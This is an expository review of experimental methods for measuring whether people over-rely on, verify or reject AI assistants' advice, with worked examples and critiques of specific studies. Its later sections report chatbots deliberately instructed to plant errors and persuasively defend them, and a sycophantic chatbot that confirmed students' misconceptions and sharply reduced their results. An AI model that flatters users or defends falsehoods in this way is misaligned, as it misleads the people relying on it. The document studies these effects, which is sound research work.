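A rational benchmark depends on the payoff rule, and counting correct answers may be the wrong rule. Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book a flight that might be delayed. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is delayed. Not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is delayed. With a 40% chance of delay, booking loses 10 cents on average and not booking gains 2 cents. A rational person would therefore not book, even if an AI correctly predicted that the flight would probably be on time. A researcher who only counted correct predictions could mistake that decision for under-reliance.

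Effort also affects the payoff. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models people who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Suppose a correct answer earns 50 cents, and avoiding the effort of solving the problem is worth 10 cents to the person. Someone who would be right 80% of the time can expect 40 − 10 = 30 cents from solving it, but 35 cents from accepting the answer of an AI that is right 70% of the time. If researchers leave out effort, they will count accepting the AI's answer as a loss, even though it is the rational choice.

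Outside experiments, people may not agree on a payoff. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites research on housing vouchers in which the priority rules reflected several aims, including favoring people with local ties and meeting health needs. Guo and colleagues offer a partial solution by checking whether one source of information is more useful than another under a wide range of payoff rules. If it is more useful under all of them, researchers can rank the two sources without choosing a rule.

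Researchers also need to know what information participants had, because the rational decision-maker knows how often the AI is right and the participants may not. In the lie-detection study, for example, people who were not told the AI's accuracy greatly overestimated how accurate the worst advisor was. A rational decision-maker who knew the true figure would have followed that advisor much less, and the framework would count the difference as the participants' loss. Researchers would then be faulting participants for not knowing something they were never told, which is close to the mistake the framework was meant to correct.

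Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI advice, 39 of which concluded that people's decisions were flawed. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, to work out the best decision. Hullman and colleagues recommend telling participants how researchers will score their decisions, and showing them example cases with the correct answers so that they can learn how reliable the AI is.

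In the used-car experiment, participants followed the AI more when they saw that its photo-based and specification-based verdicts agreed. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI's overall advice was equally accurate whether or not these verdicts agreed. But agreement between two assessments is often a sign of accuracy, so it was reasonable for participants to rely on it unless they could have learned that it was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment.

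People may also have had more information than the researchers recorded. In the study of fake videos, Guo and colleagues represented each video by seven yes-or-no labels, such as whether it was blurry or showed a flickering face. Viewers could have noticed many other features, so the true benchmark may be higher than the estimate.

Finally, the method needs a lot of data. To learn how often an AI is right about a certain kind of case, researchers need many similar cases, but every hotel review is different. If they treat each review as unique, they have only one outcome for each, and the calculation assumes that a rational person would have known it. This gives an upper bound for the benchmark, like the 45 correct answers in the example. For a lower bound, researchers can group similar cases, find the best policy for each group, and test it on held-out data. The three reanalyses used the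 upper bound, and their main conclusions held when the researchers repeated the analysis with grouped cases.

Small samples can also make people look better than they are. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right in seven of ten cases, someone who follows seven of its suggestions at random has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI. With 100 cases and an AI that is right in 60, someone who follows 95 suggestions at random has a 31% chance. Scoring slightly higher than the AI is therefore weak evidence that people can recognize its mistakes, especially if they follow nearly all of its advice.

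## Experiments that record whether people check

In most of the experiments described so far, participants had to judge an AI's advice from what was already on the screen. Chatbot users can also look for more evidence by opening a cited source, searching the web or asking a second chatbot. Researchers call these observable checks "verification behavior". Checking is separate from agreement, since people can accept an answer after checking it or reject one without checking.

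### What each trace records

Experiments on question answering mostly use the following traces as signs of checking.

| Trace | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering over or clicking a citation | The person pointed at a reference or opened it | Whether they read it, and any sources they found by other routes |
| Searching independently | The person ran a search or opened a website | What they learned there, and searches on a phone or in another browser |
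| Consulting another AI | The person opened a second chatbot or an AI summary of search results | What it answered, and whether it repeated the first chatbot's mistake |
| Time spent | How long the person took to answer | Whether they were checking, thinking or doing something else |

None of these traces captures checking from memory, as when the experienced volunteer recognizes a correct notice period.

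Citation clicks are easy to collect because they happen inside the chatbot's own interface. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems, without telling them to look at the references. Hover and click rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. The students were still satisfied with most of the systems, which Ouyang and Narechania take as a sign that the students accepted plausible answers without checking them.

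The 12% click rate could be a share of references or a share of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in another part of the study. If 12% is a share of references, it is about what a student would score by opening one source for every answer, which is reasonable checking. The same behavior would score nearly 50% on DeepSeek, which gave about two references per answer. If 12% is a share of answers, students opened no source for almost nine answers in ten.

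Participants may also not have needed a source for some answers. One question asked why leaves change color in the fall, which many undergraduates would remember from school. Hovers are even harder to interpret, because a preview may show enough text to confirm a claim, but the pointer may also cross a reference by accident.

### Who checks

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers anywhere in the browser. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The chatbot's answer to each question was already on the screen. The researchers made three of the chatbot's six answers wrong for each participant and varied which three. They also randomly gave participants a neutral chatbot or a warm one that used emojis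 and friendly language.

In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the addresses of the web pages they visited, but not what they read or typed there. An earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues had asked people whether they used other sources, and Yazan and colleagues wanted a record that didn't depend on people's willingness to report what they did.

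Most participants were consistent in whether they visited ordinary websites. Of these participants, 82 visited at least one for every one of the six questions, and 63 never visited any. Another 54 participants visited them for only some questions. Fewer participants used other AI tools, including AI summaries of search results, and 59% never opened one. About 60% never wrote to the study's chatbot. Only 13% never used an ordinary website, another AI tool or the chatbot.

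Only 1% of the ordinary web addresses participants visited were links the chatbot had provided, so a log of citation clicks would have missed nearly all of their checking on the web.

In a study by Yazan and colleagues, participants were no more likely to check the chatbot's answers when it was wrong. Checking varied mostly by participant and hardly at all by question. Participants who trusted chatbots less were more likely to visit websites and other AI tools, while those who trusted them more were more likely to ask the study's chatbot again. The researchers conclude that existing attitudes drive the decision to check.

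But they measured trust at the end of the session. By then, people who had checked could have discovered that the chatbot was often wrong, and this could have lowered their trust. The same problem affects the finding that people visited websites more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. They gave that rating after answering, when a search might already have shown them that the chatbot was wrong.

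The results may also misrepresent how many people check. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. The researchers then excluded anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, as well as people who gave nearly identical ratings throughout and consulted nothing. These rules remove careless participants but also some of the people who relied on the chatbot most, so the true share who consulted nothing is probably higher than 13%. But participants could also delete addresses from the record or search in another browser, so some who seemed not to check may have done so.

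### Whether checking improves answers

In this experiment, participants' accuracy rose with the number of AI tools they visited, but not with the number of websites. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people could use a second AI to verify a chatbot's answers.

The evidence for this advice is weak. The researchers compared people with each other and also compared each person's results across questions. People who used other AI tools more were more accurate overall, but individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual. Perhaps people who are good at finding facts also tend to consult several AI tools. People may also have consulted more tools on questions that confused them, which would hide a real benefit.

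When the chatbot was wrong, neither websites nor other AI tools significantly improved accuracy. A second AI did help when the chatbot was right, perhaps by reassuring people who might otherwise have rejected a correct answer.

The choice of questions could explain why searching the web didn't help. The researchers looked for questions that confuse chatbots and search engines, and used the most common misleading search result for each as the chatbot's wrong answer. On the plant question, the correct answer was Colombia and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. Wikipedia's page on countries with high biodiversity ranked Venezuela above Colombia, so anyone who checked there would have found support for the mistake. Searching may well work better for questions on which most websites are right.

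Some factors were linked to accuracy or agreement but not to how often participants checked. Participants who knew more about AI terms such as "hallucination" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but they didn't check more often. Participants who used the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often (*p* = 0.03), but they didn't check less often.

An earlier experiment on hiring found a clearer link between checking and good decisions. In *Check the box!* (2023), 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two and underrated one. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the pages about each applicant's background. Software recorded participants' time, clicks and page visits.

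Participants who examined these pages more also chose suitable applicants more often. The correlations between the measures of checking and the number of good choices ranged from 0.28 to 0.49. These correlations don't show that checking caused the better choices, because careful people may both check more and choose better.

The experiment also tested whether prompting people to check would help. The researchers warned one group that the system could make errors and told them to verify its ratings. For the first job, this group opened an average of 15 of the most detailed background pages, compared with eight in the control group. For the second job, they spent longer reading transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot. They rated their own decisions more highly than the control group did, but they didn't choose significantly better applicants for either job. The group's average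 score was 4.39 out of 5 for each job, compared with 4.10 and 4.46 in the control group.

Scores this close to the maximum left little room for improvement. The group also did its extra checking for the second job in the transcripts, which didn't show the dashboard's errors. It would still get credit for this effort if checking were measured by counting pages.

### Showing how uncertain an answer is

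Chatbots could help people decide what to check by showing which answers, or which parts of an answer, are uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Participants saw an AI answer with links to sources and could search the web in a panel beside it. The AI was right on four of the eight questions.

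All participants saw the same answer text, but the researchers randomly assigned them to see different information about its uncertainty. One group saw none, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the AI's argument with a score for each step, and a fourth saw highlighting on the individual words the model was least certain about.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
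|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | No significant reduction | 61.7% |
| Each step of the argument | 66.9% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant reduction | 64.8% |

Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, but didn't significantly reduce their checking. The diagram reduced searches by more than a quarter and link clicks from 0.56 to 0.32 per question, but didn't significantly change agreement. A study that measured only agreement or only checking would have missed one of these effects.

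Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking, and see this as a risk. Interviews in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) show how this could happen. Eight AI users were interviewed about designs that display a chatbot's confidence, and one took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

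The reduction in checking may have done little harm, though. People who saw the diagram were one percentage point less accurate than people who saw no uncertainty information, and the difference was not significant. They searched on 16% of the questions the AI got right and 34% of those it got wrong. The group without uncertainty information searched on 34% of questions overall, and didn't search significantly more when the AI was wrong. So the diagram may have reduced searching mainly when the AI was right. This reading is tentative, because a significant difference within one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ.

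The diagram reduced searching, but the groups did not differ significantly in how long they took. Participants who had the diagram may have used the time they saved to study it. Measuring time alone would not have shown that people were checking differently.

### Logs and self-reports

People report much more checking than citation clicks suggest. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (Nizamani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 211 students after each of seven assignments. Depending on the assignment, 93% to 100% of those who had used a language model said they had verified its output in at least one way.

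These figures and the 12% click rate for ChatGPT measure different kinds of checking, so the gap between them doesn't show that most students exaggerate. Between 71% and 82% of the students who used a model said they had checked its output with their own reasoning, and between 28% and 88% said they had run tests. A log of citation clicks would record neither. In about 19% of cases, reasoning was the only method students reported, so even a log of every search and test would have shown no checking. Between 33% and 56% reported searching the web, the method closest to opening a source.

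The units also differ. Students reported on a whole assignment, which often involved several prompts, so one check was enough to count. If someone checks each answer with a probability of 12%, independently of the others, the probability that they check at least one of five answers is 1 − 0.88⁵, or 47%.

The students were also taking a course that taught them to assess AI output and required them to explain any AI-generated work they used, so they had good reason to check the output and perhaps also to report that they had. The 12 undergraduates in the citation study were judging answers to general questions and had no assignment to hand in.

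Self-reported rates of checking also differ greatly between surveys. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, of whom 1.4% said they always verified answers and 3.9% said they never did.

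The wording and setting of the questions probably explain part of this gap. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took specific steps, such as looking up more information online or reviewing the AI's sources. The German-language survey showed people an example of a false AI answer, which may have made them answer more cautiously. Ryser and colleagues also found that some people who said they always verified output accepted AI summaries without checking them, perhaps because it didn't occur to them that a summary could be false.

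Comparing logs and self-reports from the same people on the same questions is more informative. In the medical experiment, participants who saw no uncertainty information said they had based their answer partly on their own internet search for 48% of questions when the AI was right and 57% when it was wrong. The log showed searches on only 34% of questions. Some participants may have exaggerated, but the log covered only the study's own search panel, so it would have missed searches made in another tab.

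Self-descriptions can also understate checking. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Only 33 described checking every answer, although 82 had visited a website for every question. Most of the others said it depended on the answer, for example on whether it sounded wrong. The researchers didn't ask how often participants checked, so people may have described what they usually do, or what they think a sensible person does. A stronger test would record all browser activity and have participants report, after each answer, what they had checked and how.

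### What a check is worth

A low rate of checking isn't necessarily a problem, because checking takes effort. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said she probably wouldn't follow up a source if she were in a rush. In their survey, 39% said high stakes prompted them to double-check. A respondent in the survey by Ryser and colleagues described a more complete rule, which was to check more when a mistake would matter more, when they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when it seemed illogical.

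A simple formula captures most of this reasoning:

value of a check = [*p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *f*] × *L* − *c*.

Here *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would correct a wrong answer, and *f* is the chance that it would make the person abandon a right one. *L* is the loss from ending up with a wrong answer, and *c* is the effort of checking.

Suppose the volunteer at the tenants' advice service thinks there is a 5% chance that the assistant's notice period is wrong. Looking it up takes ten minutes, would correct an error 80% of the time, and would mislead her 1% of the time if the assistant was right. If a mistake would take ten hours to fix, the check saves about 18 minutes on average, which is more than the ten it takes. If a mistake would take only half an hour to fix, the check saves less than a minute on average, so it isn't worth doing.

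Under this formula, checking can also be harmful, even when it takes no time or effort. If most websites repeat the same mistake, *d* is small and *f* may be large. For example, a participant who saw the chatbot correctly answer "Colombia" to the plant question might have switched to "Venezuela" after reading the Wikipedia page.

An experiment can pay so little for accuracy that almost any check seems a waste of time. Yazan and colleagues paid participants £12.50 an hour, plus an accuracy reward of 10 pence per question. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so even a perfect check would have earned an average of 5 pence, the pay for about 14 seconds of work. Yet 82 people visited websites for every question. Presumably they wanted to get the answers right for their own satisfaction, or thought the researchers expected them to check because they had just installed software that recorded whether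 they did. Their behavior is therefore a poor guide to how often they would check at home, where mistakes have different consequences and there is no search button under the answer.

Participants also could not know that the chatbot was wrong half the time unless they checked. Someone who assumed it was right 95% of the time had little reason to check, so they would see little evidence that the assumption was wrong.

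None of these experiments varied how much effort a check took or how serious a mistake would be, so, like the spacecraft experiments, they can't show whether people would have been better off checking more or less.

When researchers know which answers are wrong, they can at least report separately how often people checked the wrong answers and the correct ones. Suppose five of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong. One person checks ten that look doubtful, including four of the wrong ones. Another checks 50 at random, which would include two or three of the wrong ones on average. The second person's verification rate is five times as high, but the first is likely to catch more mistakes.

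## Open-ended tasks: planted errors and graded episodes

The scores described so far suit questions like the landlord's notice period, where the assistant gives one answer and the user accepts or rejects it. Suppose the volunteer at the tenants' advice service asks for help planning an information evening. The assistant proposes a venue, a date, a budget and six topics for talks. She books the venue, moves the date, ignores the budget and combines two of the topics. Researchers can't calculate a switch rate, RAIR or RSR because she had no plan of her own to switch from and nobody can say which plan was correct.

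Asking her to write a complete plan first would double her work and change how she used the assistant. Scoring the final plan as a single decision would hide that she relied on the assistant for the venue but not for the budget. Ibrahim and colleagues add that early suggestions may anchor later decisions. If the assistant's first reply mentions rent increases, she may make them the theme of the evening, and a word count would again miss the assistant's influence.

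A user's prompts also shape the advice she gets in a conversation, whereas in a two-answer experiment the researchers decide what advice participants see. A user who states a mistaken belief may get a reply that repeats it, and one who asks better questions may get better output and justifiably accept more of it.

Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by planting errors in the assistant's output and checking which ones remain in the finished work. They have also divided recorded sessions into episodes and judged each one separately.

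### Errors in a ranking, a summary and a travel plan

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people three kinds of task to do with a GPT-4 chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to make particular errors and to defend them if anyone objected.

| Task | Planted errors | Over-reliance score |
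|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking, which on the moon put matches third instead of last | How much worse the person ranked with the chatbot than without it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| Summarize a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | Errors in the summary / 11 |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong ticket prices | Errors in the plan / 20 |

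For the ranking task, participants worked alone on one setting and with the chatbot on the other. If *S* is the average distance between a participant's ranks and the experts' ranks, the score is

over-reliance = [(*S* with chatbot − *S* without) − min] / (max − min),

where min and max are the smallest and largest differences among the participants. Suppose these are −1 and 4. Someone whose ranks are off by 3 places alone and by 4.5 with the chatbot has a difference of 1.5 and scores 2.5/5, or 0.5. Someone who does equally well both times scores 0.2 rather than 0. The score therefore only compares participants with each other, and one unusual participant can change everyone else's score.

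The unaided ranking is also only a rough guide to what the person would have done alone, because it concerns a different setting. Liu and colleagues dropped three items from the scoring of each list to make the settings about equally hard on average, but someone who knows more about deserts than about the moon will still get a misleading score.

The scores for the summary and the travel plan are easier to interpret, but they are calculated as a share of all the planted errors, including any that a participant never saw. The chatbot gave its false travel details when people asked about the relevant topics. Someone who saw five of the 20 and copied them all would score 25%, the same as someone who saw all 20 and removed 15. Dividing by the number of errors that appeared in each participant's conversation would be better.

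GPT-4 also graded the travel plans by checking which false details remained. Liu and colleagues call it a paradox to have an error-prone model judge whether an answer is correct. Looking for known errors is easier than judging truth in general, but if the grader misses a false detail because the participant reworded it, that participant will look more careful than they were.

The researchers told participants to use the chatbot and set the 15-minute limits so that they would need its help to finish. Some errors may have remained because participants ran out of time to check.

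### Clustering the action logs

Liu and colleagues wanted to find signs of over-reliance that software could detect while someone is still working. A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, highlighting, deletions and pauses of more than three seconds, on both the task page and the chat page. Between 60 and 70 participants had complete logs for each task. The analysis had five steps:

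1. The researchers cut each session into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second. Each window received the participant's over-reliance score for the whole task.
2. A neural network called an autoencoder compressed each window into 64 numbers, from which it learned to reconstruct the original sequence of actions.
3. A clustering algorithm grouped windows with similar numbers, which produced 154 clusters.
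4. The researchers kept 54 clusters whose over-reliance scores were similar in the data used for clustering and in data they had held back. In 18 of these, over-reliance was significantly high or low.
5. They examined the 20 most typical sequences in each cluster and interpreted what the participants were doing.

They found five patterns:

| Task | Linked to high over-reliance | Linked to low over-reliance |
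|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | Copying and pasting five or six times a minute without editing | Copying and pasting one to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Summary and travel plan | None | Scrolling through the task page early on, with pauses |
| Ranking | Switching back to the chatbot for each item | Reading the chatbot's answer once, then ranking the items |
| Summary | Scrolling quickly, then copying or pasting a long passage | Making small edits in specific places |
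| Ranking | Pausing for a long time, then typing and revising a message to the chatbot | None |

The link between copying and over-reliance is almost automatic, because the chatbot's text contained the errors and anyone who pasted more of it without editing would end up with more of them. Early reading is a more interesting sign because in the travel task it typically came about 16 seconds after the start, before participants had much to copy.

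Participants in the cluster with the pausing pattern asked the chatbot why salt tablets were useful, or objected that the moon has no air. But the chatbot had instructions to defend its ranking, so questioning it could only produce more arguments for the error. One participant wrote that they had disagreed with it and that "it convinced me." With a chatbot that admits its mistakes, the same questions might be a sign of good judgment. The cluster includes only nine people.

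A more general problem is that every window gets the score for the whole task. If a participant keeps eight of the 11 errors in the summary, the minute in which they correct another one still counts as high over-reliance. The patterns therefore describe what people with high scores tended to do, and can't identify when someone accepted an error. Liu and colleagues nevertheless suggest using the patterns to trigger warnings during a task, although they acknowledge that they have too little data to build a predictive model.

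The overlapping windows also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A 15-minute task contains 841 windows of 60 seconds, and each shares 59 seconds with the next. A cluster can contain hundreds of windows from only a few people. The high-scoring half of the switching pattern, for example, came from seven participants. A statistical test that counts every window as a separate observation will find significant differences too easily. To show that the patterns are real, researchers would have to define them in advance and use them to predict the scores of new participants.

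### Wrong lines of code

Programming tools offer many small suggestions, so researchers can plant an error in one and see how the user responds. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (*To Tab or Not to Tab*, 2026) built a tool called Clover that suggests one line of code at a time. Some suggestions, which they call "attention checks," are deliberately wrong for what the student is trying to do, such as a line that lowers a counter when the program should raise it. They analyzed data from 55 students in a first-year Java course who had an hour to solve one exercise and did not know about the checks.

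Clover sorts each student's response to a suggestion into one of five events:

| Event | What the student does | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Tab accept | Presses Tab and doesn't immediately edit the line | Acceptance |
| Slow accept | Types out the suggested line character by character | Acceptance |
| Accept then modify | Presses Tab, then immediately changes part of the line | Rejection |
| Accept then delete | Presses Tab, then immediately deletes the line | Rejection |
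| Ignore | Does something else, such as typing a different line | Rejection |

A student fails a check by accepting the wrong line. These definitions matter because students edited a suggestion right after pressing Tab about as often as they left it alone (17.7 times on average, compared with 17.1). Judging by the average counts, students accepted about a quarter of the suggestions, but the figure would be about half if edited suggestions counted as accepted.

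The definitions can also misjudge individual cases. A student who accepts a wrong line and only renames a variable in it passes the check. A slow accept may be a coincidence, since a student who was about to write the same line would produce the same record.

The strongest result was a correlation of 0.73 between students' tab acceptance rates and the share of checks they failed. Hutchison and colleagues see frequent tab acceptance as a possible sign that students are not thinking critically about the suggestions. But part of this correlation would appear even if all students were equally attentive. If three students never read the suggestions and pressed Tab at random on 10%, 50% and 90% of them, they would on average accept 10%, 50% and 90% of the wrong lines too, and the two rates would be perfectly correlated.

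The two rates also share some data, because the tab acceptance rate is the number of tab accepts divided by all suggestions shown, including the checks. Pressing Tab on a wrong line therefore raises both rates.

It would be more informative to calculate separate acceptance rates for ordinary and wrong suggestions and then compare them, for instance with the *d*′ score from signal detection theory. Here are three invented students:

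| Student | Ordinary lines accepted | Wrong lines accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical | 60% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Selective | 60% | 5% | 1.90 |
| Reluctant | 10% | 5% | 0.36 |

The selective and reluctant students fail equally few checks, but the reluctant student avoids failing them mostly by accepting almost nothing. The uncritical and selective students accept ordinary lines equally often, so a high acceptance rate alone would not show which of them needs help.

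Clover also records dwell time, the time between a suggestion appearing and the student's next action. Students with longer average dwell times failed somewhat fewer checks (a correlation of −0.26). With 55 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.

Dwell time is hard to interpret. The average was 12 seconds, much longer than it takes to read one line. Suggestions appeared when students stopped typing, so much of that time may have gone into thinking about the program. Hutchison and colleagues note that experienced and careless students can both be quick.

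Failing checks was only weakly related to how well students did on the exercise (−0.17), and the data are compatible with no relationship. One reason may be that students could fix their mistakes, since they ran their code about 15 times on average and each run showed which tests it failed. A student who accepts a wrong line, sees a test fail and corrects the line has failed the check, but the finished program doesn't contain the error. Accepting quickly and testing afterward may be a sensible way to work when tests are quick to run. The outcome measure was also crude, because many students either passed all 26 tests or had code that did not run.

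### Plans that break a requirement

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in advice about everyday choices to test whether people examine an assistant's answer less closely if it first asks them clarifying questions. The 180 participants each worked through three imaginary decisions, such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference left to the participant. For instance, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to do it themselves or have someone else do it.

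Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the advice, and the other half saw it immediately. Everyone received one plan that met all the requirements and two that each violated one requirement. A flawed plan might respect a participant's wish to install the lock themselves but propose a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

Participants could say that they would use the plan unchanged, or mark the paragraphs they wanted changed and write a request to the assistant.

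| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Used correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Used flawed plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the error in a flawed plan | 38% | 30% |
| Average time reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The difference in naming errors was not significant, while the other differences were.

Zheng and colleagues decline to call any of these rates over-reliance or under-reliance, because people may ask for changes for reasons of taste. The table supports this caution, since participants who were shown no questions requested changes to 61% of the flawed plans but named the error in only 38%. Their miss rate is therefore 39% if every request for a change counts as catching the error, and 62% if only naming the error counts.

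The clarifying questions raised acceptance of correct and flawed plans by similar amounts, 15 and 13 percentage points. People may have become less critical, but the plans also suited them better. Without questions, the assistant picked the preferences at random, so people had more reason to ask for changes. Requests for changes based on preference fell from 19% of plans to 11% when the assistant asked first.

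The assistant asked some participants about two of the three parts of each decision. Those who answered its questions accepted 60% of the flawed plans when the error was in a part it had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in the other part. They also named the error less often, in 23% of these plans compared with 37%. Being asked about a topic may have led people to think the assistant had dealt with it. But the paragraphs about those topics also followed their stated wishes, which may have made the paragraphs more appealing. Zheng and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations.

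At the end, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had kept the flawed paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the error. They had kept it in 90% of the cases where they said they had only suspected a problem, about as often as when they had noticed nothing. Some answers may reflect hindsight, since it is easy to believe that one noticed an error after reading an explanation of it. Some participants may also have seen the error and not cared, because the scenario was imaginary and the error would have no real consequences.

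### What planted errors can estimate

How many errors people catch depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant. In a pilot, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people one plan that broke a requirement and another with a factual error that contradicted its source. Six identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the factual error. The researchers therefore used only broken requirements in the main experiment. This was reasonable, because two groups can't differ much if almost nobody in either catches the error, but it means the results can't show how often people miss errors in general.

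Real errors are also more likely on difficult or obscure matters, which users are less able to judge. A counter that runs the wrong way is easier to spot, so studies that use such errors may make people look more careful than they are. The chatbot in the experiment by Liu and colleagues had the opposite problem, because it defended every error. Liu and colleagues reply that real models sometimes stick to their mistakes too, but a model that always does so removes one of the ways users normally discover errors.

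Planted errors usually make the assistant much less reliable than a real one. Two out of three plans were flawed in the study of clarifying questions, and Liu and colleagues put 11 errors into the summary of a single short article. Someone who catches one error may then check everything else, as students in the spacecraft experiments did after seeing their aid fail. Suppose a participant misses the first of the 11 errors, spots the second and then removes the rest. Her score is 1/11, or 9%, but it would have been 100% if the assistant had made only the first error.

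Researchers could report results for the first planted error separately, since participants see it before they have caught any others. This would leave only one observation per person, so the study would need many more participants. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using planted errors to plot how often people rely on output against how often it is correct. If different groups saw different error rates, the curve would also show how much a study's results depend on its assistant being unusually unreliable.

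Participants may become suspicious even before they see an error. Hutchison and colleagues therefore kept their checks secret, which meant deceiving the students, with an ethics board's approval. Zheng and colleagues never mentioned errors, but they told participants to compare each plan with the stated requirements. Few chatbots tell users to do this, so people at home may well miss more errors.

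For these reasons, planted errors are better suited to comparing groups than to estimating how often people over-rely on assistants in daily life. If two randomly assigned groups see the same errors, the unusual error rate affects both, so a difference between them is still evidence that the treatment mattered. That difference may be larger or smaller when errors are rare.

### Grading episodes of a programming session

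Researchers can also plant errors in the task instead of the advice and then judge how people use the assistant to find them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) did this to study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. They asked 24 undergraduates to improve two machine learning programs, each with four planted errors. Because the researchers knew the errors and how to fix them, they could judge whether any piece of advice was helpful, however the student had phrased the question.

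Each student used a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's apparent misconceptions, which another model had inferred. Only one had instructions to be sycophantic. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program.

Two researchers then coded the sessions. They divided each one into three kinds of event: a question from the user, a response from the chatbot, and a change to the code. They labeled what happened in each event and, for responses and code changes, whether it helped. Next they grouped consecutive events with a single goal into an episode and gave each episode one of five labels:

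| Label | Typical episode |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | The student states a misconception, the chatbot confirms it, and the student applies unsuitable code |
| Under-reliance | The chatbot gives helpful advice, and the student ignores it |
| Appropriate reliance on the chatbot | The chatbot gives helpful advice, and the student applies it |
| Appropriate self-reliance | The chatbot confirms a misconception, but the student doesn't act on it |
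| Conceptual | The student asks about an idea and changes no code |

Over-reliance here begins with a mistake the student already believes. RAIR and RSR exclude such cases, so they would not capture most of the harm a sycophantic chatbot can do.

Students spent about 47% of their time over-relying on the sycophantic chatbot and 3% over-relying on the other one. With both, they asked questions based on misconceptions about equally often and relied on the chatbot in a similar share of episodes. Counting only how often students followed the advice would have shown no difference between the chatbots.

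One student asked the sycophantic chatbot a question based on a misconception, received code unrelated to the real problem, and spent several turns trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said. Another student insisted to the less sycophantic chatbot that a model was not overfitting (learning its training examples too closely to work well on new data). The student ignored the chatbot's accurate correction and later rated the chatbot unreliable.

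The gap between 47% and 3% is partly due to how over-reliance is defined. An episode typically counts as over-reliance only if the chatbot confirms a misconception, and the researchers designed one chatbot to do this much more often. To find out whether students became less critical, one would have to calculate how often they acted on a misconception when the chatbot confirmed it.

Measuring time instead of counting episodes can also exaggerate the difference. A student may spend ten minutes on bad code that won't run before abandoning it, but one minute applying bad code that runs. The first episode would then count ten times as much, even though the student made the same decision to trust the chatbot in both.

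The students' results provide evidence that doesn't depend on the coding. With the less sycophantic chatbot, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement in their program's F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. With the sycophantic chatbot, they achieved 5%, not significantly different from no improvement. Sycophancy clearly did harm in this experiment, even if the 47% is a rough measure of over-reliance.

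How far to trust the labels depends on whether different coders would assign the same ones. Bo and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how much coders agree beyond chance. If two coders agree on 82% of events and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.82 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.70. The two coders independently labeled six of the 48 sessions and reached a kappa of 0.71 overall. Agreement was highest for the type of code change (0.82) and lowest for its outcome (0.58). The lower agreement on outcome is a weakness because deciding whether a student over-relied depends largely on whether the code change was appropriate.

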